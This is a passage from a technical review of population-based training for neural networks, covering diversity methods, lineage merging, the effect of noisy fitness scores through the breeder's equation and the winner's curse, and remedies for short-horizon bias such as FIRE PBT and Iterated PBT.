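where d is the distance between their two lists of actions and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical agents have a similarity of 1. Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), arranges the similarities of all pairs in a square table and takes its determinant, a single number that measures the volume the population covers. For two agents it is 1 − k².

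The usual alternative is the average distance between agents, which can't always detect duplicates. Suppose three agents each take one action, a number between 0 and 1. If they choose 0, 0 and 1, the average distance is 0.67. If they choose 0, 0.5 and 1, it is also 0.67, although only the second group has three different behaviours. With ℓ = 0.5, the determinant is 0 for the first group and 0.35 for the second.

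DvD trains all the agents together to raise the sum of their rewards plus λ times this determinant. A bandit algorithm periodically sets λ to 0 or 0.5, based on which value has more often been followed by a higher reward. In one test, five agents had to reach a goal behind a wall, with a reward that grew as they got closer. Heading straight for the goal ended at the wall with a score of −800, while going around the wall lowered the reward at first but eventually led to a score above −600. DvD solved the task in all ten runs, while ordinary evolution strategies and an older method that rewards novelty got stuck at the wall.

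A simulated humanoid task has a similar trap, because an agent can collect about 5,000 points by standing still. After a million steps in total, DvD's best agent out of five reached a median of 6,091 points, which requires moving forward. Five agents without the diversity term reached 5,654 and a single agent reached 5,727, so a population alone did not help. DvD took longer to run, and the developer still has to choose the number of agents, because with too many, each explores only briefly.

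DvD's agents never copy one another, and adding PBT's copying step would work against the diversity term. A worker and its fresh copy behave identically, so a single copy would reduce the determinant to zero, and it would stay close to zero until further training made the two behave differently. Anyone combining the methods would have to either copy rarely or use a diversity measure that penalizes similar agents less.

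### One champion for each behaviour

Quality-diversity methods look for many good solutions that differ from one another. The best known, MAP-Elites, is described in *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017). It divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, so a new solution competes only with the one in its own cell. One of the first uses was to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk in a straight line, each using its legs differently. If the grid recorded five levels of use for each leg, it would have 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and a gait that hardly used the left front leg would keep its place even if gaits in other cells were faster. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this kind of variety let a robot cope with damage.

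MAP-Elites prevents one behaviour from taking over, but it doesn't preserve lineages. A mutated copy of a network from one cell may replace the network in another, so every cell could eventually hold descendants of one initial network. Losing lineages seems acceptable if the aim is to keep different behaviours, since their ancestry has no value in itself.

Someone usually has to choose the dimensions of the grid, which is a drawback. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of describing a walking robot by its final position, which suits that task but not most others. Newer methods learn the description from what the agents observe. Random mutation is also a weak way to improve large networks. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes a version that produces half of its new solutions with reinforcement learning gradients. This version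 evolved good controllers where mutation alone had failed.

Pierrot and Flajolet came closest to combining MAP-Elites directly with PBT in 2023. According to *Quality Diversity in the Amorphous Fortress (QD-AF)* (2023), they filled a MAP-Elites grid with complete reinforcement learning agents, and their method learned the agents' hyperparameters during the run. This saved manual tuning and improved performance in the environments they tested.

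### Combining lineages instead of choosing one

Lineages A and B each have something the other lacks, so another possible solution is to combine their weights. Sexual reproduction does something similar with genes. When two useful mutations arise in different asexual lineages, no descendant can inherit both, so the lineages compete and one mutation disappears. Sex can combine the mutations in one descendant, which lets a population adapt faster. Biologists call this the Fisher–Muller effect.

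Gilestro looked for the effect in language models by training three copies of one model on different families of tasks and averaging the changes from training. With a model of 0.5 billion weights, the best merged version answered 65% of questions correctly, against 59% for the best specialist. With 7 billion weights, the figures were 87% and 81%. But on deliberately harder tasks, plain averaging only matched the best specialist, at 41%. Averaging dilutes a skill that only one of the models has, so keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one did better, at 50%.

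For PBT, the greater difficulty is that workers start from different random weights. Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them unit by unit produces a poor network. Gilestro showed with small image classifiers that reordering and rescaling the units first removes almost all of this problem. It did not help when the two networks had learned contradictory labels for the same images, and the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of contradictory labels rose. Agents that train with different partners can develop similarly conflicting conventions. After takeover, the workers share an ancestor and should be easier to merge, but merging them also brings less benefit.

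Repeated merging also worked poorly in a population of three language-model lineages that each learned a new skill every generation. Lineages that had to merge every generation reached 65% accuracy, then fell to 27% by the sixth. Lineages that could refuse a merge that lowered their score ended at 79%, about the same as lineages that never merged. Merging did help at first, so it seems to have combined skills sooner without raising final accuracy. But every lineage would eventually have learned every skill anyway, unlike PBT workers that have found different solutions. None of these results show whether merging would help those workers.

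### When a single winner is the goal

There is a good argument that takeover is not a problem, because PBT returns only one network and each copy moves a machine from a weak network to a stronger one. A population that kept 20 unrelated lineages to the end would use most of its compute on networks the developer would discard. Borghi and colleagues treat convergence on the best hyperparameters as the result their theory should prove.

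Their equations also show why convergence can come too early. If m is the population's average hyperparameter value, then

dm/dt = m* − m

where m* is the average after weighting each worker by exp(fitness). Random mutations cancel out on average, so only selection moves m. Suppose three workers have the values 1, 2 and 3, with fitness equal to the value. Then m is 2 and m* is about 2.58, so the average rises. If all three have the value 2, then m* is also 2 and the average stays where it is, although 3 would be better. Selection needs differences to act on, and it removes them as it acts. Mutation keeps supplying new hyperparameter values, but a population that has copied one network's weights gets new variety in its weights only from further training.

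Jaderberg and colleagues attributed the single winner in their family trees to greedy copying, but they also pointed out that PBT had followed several promising solutions for a long time before settling on one, which most optimisers can't do. Whether that is long enough depends on the task.

Extra diversity helps little when the reward already leads towards the one good solution. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested this on four standard control tasks. The older novelty method, which rewards each agent for its distance from the others, failed to train on any of them, and its agents often abandoned behaviour that had been working. DvD, which can switch its diversity term off, did only slightly worse than training on reward alone, and did better on a two-legged walker known to have a misleading local optimum.

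Variety is more useful if the task will change. Nisioti and colleagues trained agents on sequences of 20 tasks, changing the physics, the observations or the effect of each action without telling the agent. They found that a genetic algorithm, which mutates the weights at random and keeps the best networks, was the best at learning new tasks. Its population was much more spread out than that of evolution strategies, so when the task changed, a distant member might already be able to do the new one, and selection let it take over. Rewarding novel behaviour further improved learning of new tasks, but the population forgot more of the old ones, because a takeover by a distant member also discards what the previous leader had learned.

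Diversity is most useful when the developer wants the whole population and not just its best member, as with the training partners in *PopGen*. Partners in larger sets behaved more differently from one another, and adding a fourth partner improved the cooperating agent's performance with unfamiliar partners by 34%. Twenty workers that had all recently copied the same Overcooked player would probably be a poor substitute, since they would all play in nearly the same way.

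## What happens when fitness is measured with noise

A score always reflects both a network's quality and the circumstances of its evaluation. An agent's average over ten games depends on which mazes or opponents it happened to get, and a language model's accuracy depends on which puzzles are in the validation set. Most copying rounds therefore fall somewhere between pure drift and the selection of better networks, and their value depends on how large the luck in the scores is compared with the real differences between workers.

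### Luck in the weights and luck in the score

Copying a worker's weights passes on what the worker learned from a lucky discovery during exploration, but not its luck in evaluation. Suppose a worker rarely finds the goal of a maze, but started next to it several times in its latest evaluation. A worker that copies those weights gets new starting positions and scores lower.

Doulazmi and colleagues averaged each fitness score over 512 episodes, so luck in evaluation can hardly explain the gains from copying in the runs where they gave all workers the same hyperparameters. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so theirs was about 4% of the standard deviation between single episodes, compared with about 32% for an average over ten episodes.

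In the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments, fitness was a worker's average return over its last ten training episodes. The two sorts of luck are harder to separate there because the worker also learned from those episodes. A lucky streak raised the worker's score and also pushed its weights towards whatever it had done during the streak.

### How much of a measured lead is real

Write a worker's measured fitness as m = q + ε. Here q is its real quality, meaning the score it would average over endless evaluation, and ε is the luck of this particular evaluation. Across the population, q has standard deviation s. The luck has an average of zero and standard deviation e, and has nothing to do with q. The variance of the measured scores is then s² + e², and the reliability is the share of it that comes from real differences:

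h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Reliability also gives the best estimate of a worker's quality from its score. The straight line that best predicts q from m has the slope Cov(q, m) / Var(m). Since the luck is unrelated to q, the covariance is s², so the slope is h². If q and ε are normally distributed, a worker that scores d points above the population's average is really h²d points above it, on average. The same holds for any group of workers that a rule picks by score:

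R = h²S

This is the breeder's equation. S is the selected group's measured lead over the whole population, and R is its real lead. For a cattle breeder, S is how much more milk the selected parents' line gave than the herd average, and R is how much of that advantage their offspring keep. Good pasture raises a cow's yield without changing her genes, so her calves don't inherit the gain. A PBT copy inherits every weight, so it loses only the part of the measured lead that came from evaluation noise.

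The part of the lead that disappears, S − R = (1 − h²)S, is the winner's curse. For the best of N workers, S is κ√(s² + e²), where κ is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 workers).

Suppose the real qualities of 20 workers have a standard deviation of 3 points and each evaluation has an error of 4 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the reliability is 9/25 = 0.36. The highest-scoring worker appears 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points above average but is really only 0.36 × 9.3 = 3.4 points above. Quadrupling the amount of evaluation halves the noise. The table also shows a population whose real spread has shrunk.

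| Real spread | Noise | Reliability | Measured lead of the best worker | Its real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.36 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2 (4 times the evaluation) | 0.69 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1 (16 times the evaluation) | 0.90 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

With perfect measurement the real lead would be 5.6 points, so the first extra evaluations help much more than later ones. The last row shows what happens to a population as one lineage takes over. Copying makes the workers more alike, which lowers the reliability even though the evaluation has not changed. The leader still appears nearly 8 points ahead, but choosing it is little better than choosing at random.

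Noisy scores cause more mistaken copies in a binary tournament than under truncation selection. The chance that the better of two random workers scores higher is 1/2 + arcsin(h)/π, where h is the square root of the reliability. In the original example that is 70%, so in a binary tournament about 30% of copies replace a better network with a worse one. Under truncation selection at 20%, only about 10% do, because the top four and bottom four workers are far apart in score. One round of truncation then raises the population's real average by about 1.0 points, compared with 1.6 if the scores were exact.

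### What ten episodes can detect

Welch's t-test is meant to keep workers from copying opponents that scored higher only by luck. The table gives the chance that a worker copies a randomly drawn opponent that is really better, when each has ten episode returns and the returns are normally distributed. The gap between them is measured in standard deviations of a single episode's return.

| Real gap | Copies whenever the opponent's average is higher | Copies only if the t-test is also significant at 5% |
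|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 18% |
| 1 | 99% | 56% |
| 1.5 | almost 100% | 89% |

In the worked example, an error of 4 points on a ten-episode average means a standard deviation of 12.6 points per episode. The real gap between two randomly drawn workers is typically around 4 points, a third of that standard deviation. With ten episodes each, the test would detect such a gap about one time in ten, and it reaches an 80% chance of detection only when the gap is about 17 points. Detecting a 4-point gap 80% of the time would take about 160 episodes from each worker.

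The t-test prevents most copying between equally good workers. In a plain tournament among 20 such workers, takeover by drift takes about 36 rounds. With the t-test, only one worker in 40 copies another each round, and takeover by drift would take roughly 700 rounds, over three times as many as the 2017 translation runs had.

Game returns are often far from normally distributed, which makes Welch's test less predictable. Suppose an episode's only result is whether the agent reaches the goal, and one worker succeeds in seven of ten episodes while its opponent succeeds in all ten. Then t is 1.96, below the 2.26 the test requires in this case, so the worker keeps its weights.

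### Old scores and reused validation sets

A lucky score can distort selection for more than one round if no new evaluation replaces it. An older version of Ray's PBT scheduler ranks each worker by the last score it reported. It saves a top worker's checkpoint when that score arrives and doesn't evaluate it again before another worker loads it. Several weak workers can therefore copy the same lucky worker before its next report. If there are more workers than machines, the scheduler pauses workers in turn, and a paused worker keeps its old score in the ranking.

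The 2017 algorithm evaluates each new copy immediately but does not re-evaluate its parent, which keeps its old score even if that score was high by luck. This may partly explain why some copies in the Atari family tree scored far below their parents, though unstable training could have the same effect.

Archives of old networks accumulate lucky scores. If 20 equally good workers are evaluated with an error whose standard deviation is 4 points, the best score in one round is about 7.5 points too high on average. Over ten rounds they produce 200 scores, and the best of those is about 11 points too high. Xu and colleagues let workers copy older networks that scored at least as well as the current best, so their pool may include networks with lucky scores. While the population is improving quickly, newer networks soon beat those scores. Late in training, when each round improves performance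 by a point or less, a lucky score can remain the best for much longer.

Evaluating a network again doesn't help if the evaluation always uses the same examples. A translation network may happen to suit the particular sentences in the validation set. This advantage is in the weights, so a worker that copies them inherits it, just as it would inherit a useful change found during exploration. Both networks will then score well in every later round without being any better at translation in general.

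Jaderberg and colleagues used one validation set throughout their translation runs. PBT raised the BLEU score over the hand-tuned baseline by 0.52 on that set, from 23.71 to 24.23, but by only 0.35 on the separate test set. The smaller test gain could be due to overfitting to the validation set, but the two sets differ and the paper gives no error bars. The gain did not shrink in this way for their image generators. PBT's advantage was about 0.4 on the version of the Inception score used for selection and 0.44 on the standard version.

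### Reporting the best worker

PBT returns its best-scoring worker, and papers usually report that worker's score, as Jaderberg and colleagues did. If the reported score is the same noisy score that picked the winner, it tends to overstate the winner's performance, an effect called the winner's curse.

Treating random search in the same way doesn't make the comparison fair, because the size of the bias depends on how different the workers are. For normally distributed scores it is

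κe² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose each method has 20 workers and an evaluation error of 4 points. Random search keeps bad settings to the end, so its workers might have a spread of 10 points in true performance, and its best score would be 2.8 points too high. PBT's workers descend from recent common ancestors, so their spread might be only 1 point, and its best score would be 7.2 points too high. PBT would then appear 4.4 points better than random search even if their top-scoring workers were equally good.

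A second evaluation solves this problem and takes little compute, since only the winner needs it. *Sample Factory* reports 100 new matches between the highest-scoring Doom agent from a population trained against copies of itself and the highest-scoring agent from a population trained against scripted opponents. The first agent won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. These matches played no part in selecting the agents.

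### Measurements from loops that select prompts

Direct measurements of evaluation noise in PBT seem to be scarce. To measure reliability, researchers would have to freeze a whole population several times during a run and score each worker repeatedly, and they mostly use that compute for training. Xu and colleagues describe their validation scores as noisy, and Doulazmi and colleagues average over many episodes, but this doesn't establish how much of one worker's typical lead over another is real rather than noise.

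The closest measurements come from two 2026 studies of loops that improve the text or software around a language model. These loops propose a new prompt or tool, score it, and keep it if the score is higher. They copy no weights and do no gradient training, but they share PBT's problem of choosing from noisy scores.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on the same small set of questions every time and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also used 600 questions that played no part in the choice.

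In one set of runs, they scored every rewrite, including the rejected ones, on the held-out questions so they could compare the winner's real advantage over the other rewrites (R) with its measured advantage (S). With 16 selection questions, R was 1% to 51% of S, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the breeder's equation predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.06. It tended to predict too high a ratio when a few rewrites scored very badly, because the normal distribution it assumes doesn't allow for such outliers.

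Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study before the first run. The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The worst case was a task of sorting customers' banking questions, with 16 selection questions. The score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points lower than it started.

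Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied loops that evolve an AI agent's prompts, written skills, memories or scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent). In one experiment, they tried each of 100 candidate skills many times on command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. A single attempt per task identified the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The correlation between a single score and a skill's estimated quality was 0.054, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.003.

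The skills did differ, since a separate pool contained some that were better than luck could explain by about 3 points, but the loops could not detect a difference that small. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every intermediate version from eight runs each of two popular methods, using eight attempts per task instead of one. By the loops' own scores, performance had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In the new evaluations, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

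Noisy choices also made separate runs of the same method drift apart. All runs began with the same text, and by the end their real quality had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points. This matters when researchers compare methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ between two methods, each needs about

N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

runs, where τ is the standard deviation of real quality between runs and σ is the evaluation error. A typical published advantage in this field is 3.4 points, and to confirm one on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs per method. In PBT, a single run means training a whole population. With three runs per method, as in the 2017 Atari experiments, the formula gives an 80% chance only for differences of at least 2.3 standard deviations.

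The equations also apply to PBT, but probably with different numbers. Workers with different learning rates can differ far more than two versions of a prompt, especially if some have collapsed, and these larger differences raise reliability. A wrong choice also tends to do less harm in PBT. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's instrumented runs were improvements, so a loop that chose by luck usually made things worse. A randomly chosen PBT worker is on average as good as the others, and all of them continue to learn. Zeng and colleagues say that methods that update weights may face different limits.

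### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to evaluate for longer. Suppose each copying round has 45 minutes of training and 5 minutes of evaluation. Quadrupling the evaluation time lengthens the round to 65 minutes, so a run of fixed length has 23% fewer rounds and 23% less training. In the worked example, each round would then improve the population's real average by 1.3 points instead of 1.0. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the workers would have learned by training for the extra 15 minutes instead.

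Evidence from whole runs is mixed. Hu and Tang found that the larger selection set raised their smallest model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task but made no clear difference on school mathematics. They also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, with a fixed budget of evaluations. With 16 validation questions, GEPA could try ten times as many candidates as with 256, and its gain on classification was about the same (18.5 points against 19.0). PBT has the same trade-off between measuring each worker well and having more workers.

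Giving all workers the same questions or starting positions removes some of the noise without extra evaluation. A hard question then lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking, so only luck that differs between workers can affect the ranking.

Re-evaluating only the workers that look good takes fewer evaluations. Evaluating all 20 workers four times instead of once adds 60 evaluations per round, while doing so for only the top four adds 12. Stork, Tichelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior-based Neuroevolutionary Training in Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of this to evolve small networks without gradients. Their algorithm evaluates the current champion again in every iteration and keeps the mean of all its scores. If a new network's single score beats that mean, the algorithm tests it at least as many times as the champion and replaces the champion only if its own mean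 is higher. One of their tests used a real robot arm that tilts a marble maze, where the marble sometimes lodged against a brick and the camera sometimes misread its position. They credit the re-evaluation with more stable learning, but they didn't run the algorithm without it, so its contribution is unknown.

Significance tests need no extra evaluation, but they reject real improvements. On the classification task, Hu and Tang's loops with a strict test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below loops that just kept the best-scoring rewrite. A milder rule picked the best-scoring rewrite on one half of the questions and confirmed it on the other. Over all tasks, loops with this rule ended 1.6 points below loops that just kept the best-scoring rewrite, a difference that could be due to chance.

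Hu and Tang also derive the measured gain that a change should exceed if the aim is the largest expected improvement in that round. With independent noise, it is

−μe² / s²

where μ is the average real effect of a proposed change. For rewrites that usually do harm, μ is negative and the threshold is high. In a PBT tournament, the opponent is on average neither better nor worse, so μ is about zero and so is the threshold. A worker that wants the largest immediate gain should copy any opponent that scored higher, however small the gap. The case for a t-test in PBT therefore rests on preserving variety for later rounds. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* applies its significance test to whole training curves, which brings many more measurements to bear on each decision.

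Minimum gaps have a similar purpose, but a gap defined by the spread of the scores gives little protection against noise. In Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, the documentation for a robot simulator, a worker counts as an underperformer only if it scores below the population's average by both a set number of standard deviations and a fixed amount. Suppose all workers are equally good, the set number is 1, and the fixed amount is very small. Noise alone then creates the spread, and about 16% of the workers count as underperformers. A fixed amount larger than the noise would stop them from copying.

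Shrinkage multiplies each worker's measured lead by the reliability, which turns 9.3 points into 3.4. If all workers have the same reliability, their order stays the same, so truncation selection makes the same choices. Shrinkage can change the order when some workers have had more evaluation than others. A worker that leads by 8 points with a reliability of 0.2 has an expected real lead of 1.6, less than the 2.8 of a worker that leads by 4 with a reliability of 0.7. Hu and Tang tested a rule that used shrinkage to decide whether to accept a rewrite. Whole runs ended 2.1 points below those with the simple rule, though the margin of error on that difference just includes zero.

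Fresh validation data removes the luck that workers inherit along with their weights. In games, getting it takes only more simulation time, but new puzzles or translations with reliable answers may be expensive. Asynchronous workers should also get the same fresh questions at the same stage of training, or they lose the benefit of a shared test. In one setting, with three runs, Hu and Tang drew new questions every generation, and the final gain didn't improve.

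Hu and Tang made the reported gains more accurate by scoring the first and last instructions of each 16-question loop on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the gains.

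## Why fast early improvement is favoured over slower, better training

Even a perfectly accurate score measures only how good a network is when it is evaluated. PBT compares workers after a short stretch of training, so it favours settings that raise the score quickly over settings that would raise it more later on. Workers with the slower settings copy another network before those settings can produce their larger gains. This is short-horizon bias, which papers on PBT usually call greediness.

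### How an early learning-rate cut wins

Small random batches add a slight error to every gradient step. In directions where the loss is steep, a high learning rate turns these errors into large jumps, so the weights bounce around their best values instead of settling. Cutting the learning rate reduces the bouncing, and the score rises almost at once. In directions where the loss slopes very gently, the weights need a high learning rate to make progress, so they hardly move after the cut.

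Take a network with one weight in a steep direction and one in a shallow direction. Its score is 100 minus the points it loses in each. At a learning rate of η, the bouncing of the steep weight settles at a cost of

18η / (2 − η)

points. The shallow weight costs 10 points at the start, and each training step multiplies that cost by (1 − 0.01η)². Workers A and B have both been training at 0.5, where the bouncing costs 6 points, so both score 84. B now cuts its rate to 0.05.

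| Steps after the cut | A (rate stays at 0.5) | B (rate cut to 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 50 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| 150 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| 500 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

B leads for a little over 100 steps, but A can make the same cut later. If A waits until step 450, its score rises by more than 5 points in the last 50 steps and it finishes at 99.4, because its shallow weight has almost reached its best value. B's shallow weight still lowers its score by 6 points at the end.

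With a copying round every 50 steps, A never gets that far. B leads by 90.0 to 87.9 at the first round, so A copies B's weights and learning rate. Selection then keeps the population from returning to a higher rate. Over the next 50 steps, a worker that raises its rate from 0.05 to 0.06 gains 0.090 points from faster progress but loses 0.095 to extra bouncing. A worker that returns to 0.5 scores 88.2 at the next round, against 90.5 for one that stays at 0.05, so it is overwritten. The run ends at about 93.5 instead of 99.4.

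### The same bias in earlier tuning methods

The example simplifies a problem that Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They studied methods that tune hyperparameters by gradient descent. Such a method trains a network for a short stretch, calculates how a small change in the learning rate would have changed the resulting loss, and adjusts the rate accordingly. Tuning can take thousands of adjustments, so each stretch has to be far shorter than a full training run.

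The test problem had 1,000 weights, with slopes ranging from steep to shallow, and 250 training steps. At each step, one schedule minimised the loss one step ahead, and it ended with a loss of 63.86. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the final loss reached 4.25. The tuned schedule made little progress in the steep directions at first. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps while the loss fell in the shallow directions, then began to lower the rate.

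Wu and colleagues also proved that the bias towards fast early improvement needs both noisy gradients and uneven slopes. Without noise, or if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy, choosing the best learning rate for the next step also gives the best final result. Most neural network training has both noise and uneven slopes.

They then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that reads handwritten digits, looking 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps ahead. The exponent that sets how fast the rate decays was more than a hundred times larger for the shortest horizon than for the longest. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was over a thousand times higher under the 100-step schedule than under the 20,000-step one. When they instead adjusted the rate during training, looking five steps ahead, the rate quickly dropped to a tiny value regardless of where it started.

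PBT copies networks instead of computing gradients with respect to the learning rate, but it also evaluates a learning rate by performance a short time later. The training periods between its evaluations are longer than most of those in Wu and colleagues' experiments, though each is still a small part of the run.

### FIRE PBT

The bias shows up clearly on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, DeepMind researchers tuned only the learning rate, using 50 workers and a copying round every 2,400 steps, or about two passes through the photographs. PBT lowered the rate from the start, and its best network classified 70.9% of the test images correctly. For comparison, 50 workers followed a hand-made schedule, each multiplying the whole schedule by its own factor. The schedule starts with a high rate and divides it by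 ten at passes 30, 60 and 80. This approach reached 76.0%.

The paper's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the workers into groups. In the 50-worker version there are four groups of eight, and the other 18 workers are evaluators. Each group runs ordinary PBT internally, but only the first uses validation accuracy as its fitness. The second group is the parent of the first, the third is the parent of the second, and the fourth is the parent of the third. Parents get credit for producing weights that improve quickly under their child group's hyperparameters. An evaluator measures this as follows:

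1. It copies the weights of the parent-group worker that has gone longest without a test, and the hyperparameters of the best worker in the child group.
2. It trains from there and records its validation accuracy every 200 steps.
3. FIRE PBT compares this curve with the curves of the other workers in the same parent group. For each pair, it finds the point where the lower curve reaches the other's starting accuracy, follows both for the same number of steps, and takes the difference between their best scores. The sum of these differences is the parent's fitness.
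4. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the child-group worker whose hyperparameters it copied, that worker takes the evaluator's weights. If this looks unlikely, the evaluator stops and tests another parent.

In the two-weight example, an evaluator would take A's weights at step 50, when A scores 87.9, and train them at B's rate of 0.05. After another 50 steps, those weights would score 93.7, while B would have reached 90.5. A therefore gets credit for its progress in the shallow direction, which its own score had hidden. B's group gets the better weights, and A's group can go on training at a high rate.

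FIRE PBT assumes that, of two networks with similar performance and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. It also assumes that training curves flatten over time if the hyperparameters don't change. When one curve lies entirely above another, FIRE PBT uses the second assumption and lowers the higher curve to check whether that curve is also improving faster. Doulazmi and colleagues call the first assumption "quite strong". For example, a simulated humanoid that is quickly learning to run on one leg would look promising by its rate of improvement until it stopped improving.

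These are average test accuracies over five experiments. For the last column, the researchers trained a new network from scratch on the schedule found in each experiment, using the full training set.

| Method | Workers | Test accuracy | New network, same schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made schedule | 50 | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| PBT | 50 | 70.9% | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
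| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.1% | 76.5% |

FIRE PBT roughly matched the hand-made schedule without being given its shape. In the last column, a new network trained on PBT's schedule did almost as badly as the original, so the fault lay in the schedule and not in the particular weights that PBT had copied.

The paper also tested FIRE PBT on two reinforcement learning tasks, using two groups of 18 networks each, plus 14 evaluators. FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final performance than both PBT and random search, though with only three experiments per method.

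### Multiple-Frequencies PBT

Doulazmi and colleagues argue that long-term performance is best measured directly rather than extrapolated from training curves, so they let some workers train longer before judging them. Their 32 workers form four groups of eight, which hold copying rounds every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. The groups that copy often pick up quick gains, and the groups that copy rarely preserve workers whose settings take longer to improve performance.

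If a worker in a fast group falls behind one in a slow group, it may copy the slow worker's weights and hyperparameters, since losing to a slower group suggests that the fast group has been greedy. A slow worker that copies from a fast one takes only the weights, and gets its hyperparameters from the best worker in its own group. In the two-weight example, a slow group could use B's weights without adopting the learning rate of 0.05.

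The table gives scores on simulated robot tasks after a billion steps. Each is the average of the middle half of seven runs.

| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple-Frequencies PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| Cheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The new method also led after 50 million steps, but by much smaller margins. The learning rates on the humanoid task show how the groups work together. In a run of three billion steps, the ancestors of the best final worker briefly raised the rate and then lowered it. Slow groups then reduced it gradually over a long stretch, and fast groups finished with a steep cut. In one ordinary PBT run on the same task, the rate collapsed and the score stopped improving after 340 million steps.

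Letting slow workers copy hyperparameters from fast ones made the results worse. But hyperparameter schedules explain only part of the method's advantage. The method also improved performance significantly when every worker used the same fixed hyperparameters, presumably because the slow groups preserve diversity.

Two simpler fixes were less successful. Increasing PBT's population from 32 to 64 made it worse on the humanoid, possibly because a larger population sooner finds a poor solution that looks good at first. Putting the best old networks back into the population every 50 rounds helped the hopper recover from sudden collapses, but on the humanoid the saved networks soon all came from the same poor solution.

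### Iterated PBT

In an eight-worker comparison by Chebykin and colleagues, FIRE PBT had the lowest average of the five older methods, probably because splitting the workers into four groups made each group too small. Their own method, Iterated PBT, keeps the population together and doubles the copying interval at every restart.

A restart happens when the population stagnates, meaning its smoothed best score either has not risen for three rounds in a row or has gained less than one standard deviation over the last 15 rounds. The standard deviation is calculated from all the best scores since the previous restart. Neither rule requires knowing what a good score is on the task.

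At a restart, copies of the best workers replace the rest. Half the population then gets entirely new random weights. The other half keeps a faint version of the old ones:

θ_new = 0.2 · θ_old + 0.1 · θ_random

This preserves some of what the networks have learned and gives them a chance to leave a poor solution. It works on any network, whereas BG-PBT, the earlier method with restarts, passes on knowledge by imitation and needs a different procedure for each kind of task. The results were about the same on the two robot tasks where Chebykin and colleagues tried both. Using the old weights unchanged, or discarding them all, was substantially worse.

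Half the workers also restart with random hyperparameters. For the other half, a statistical model proposes values based on what happened after earlier restarts. It scores each set of starting values by the best result that any descendant of the worker that used them reached, a much longer horizon than a single copying interval. Some short-horizon bias remains, because a slow starter overwritten in the first round has no later descendants, so its starting values score poorly. Chebykin and colleagues consider this desirable because it steers the search away from uncompetitive weights.

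Over four image tasks and four robot tasks, Iterated PBT did significantly better than three methods that don't copy weights between workers: random search; SMAC3, which uses a statistical model to choose settings; and ASHA, which repeatedly stops the weakest networks and gives the rest more training. For fairness, these three methods could also tune a learning-rate schedule that periodically raises the rate again. Each method had the compute of eight full training runs.

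### Training new networks on the discovered schedules

Chebykin and colleagues took the best schedule from each of eight Iterated PBT runs and used it to train new networks from different random weights. On the humanoid task, they did the same with schedules from ASHA.

| Task | Method | Original result | New network, same schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Iterated PBT | 92.8% | 93.0% |
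| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Iterated PBT | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Iterated PBT | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Humanoid | Iterated PBT | 9,272 | 6,939 |
| Humanoid | ASHA | 8,241 | 6,197 |

On the image tasks, the schedules worked just as well on new networks, so it makes sense to treat PBT there as a search for schedules.

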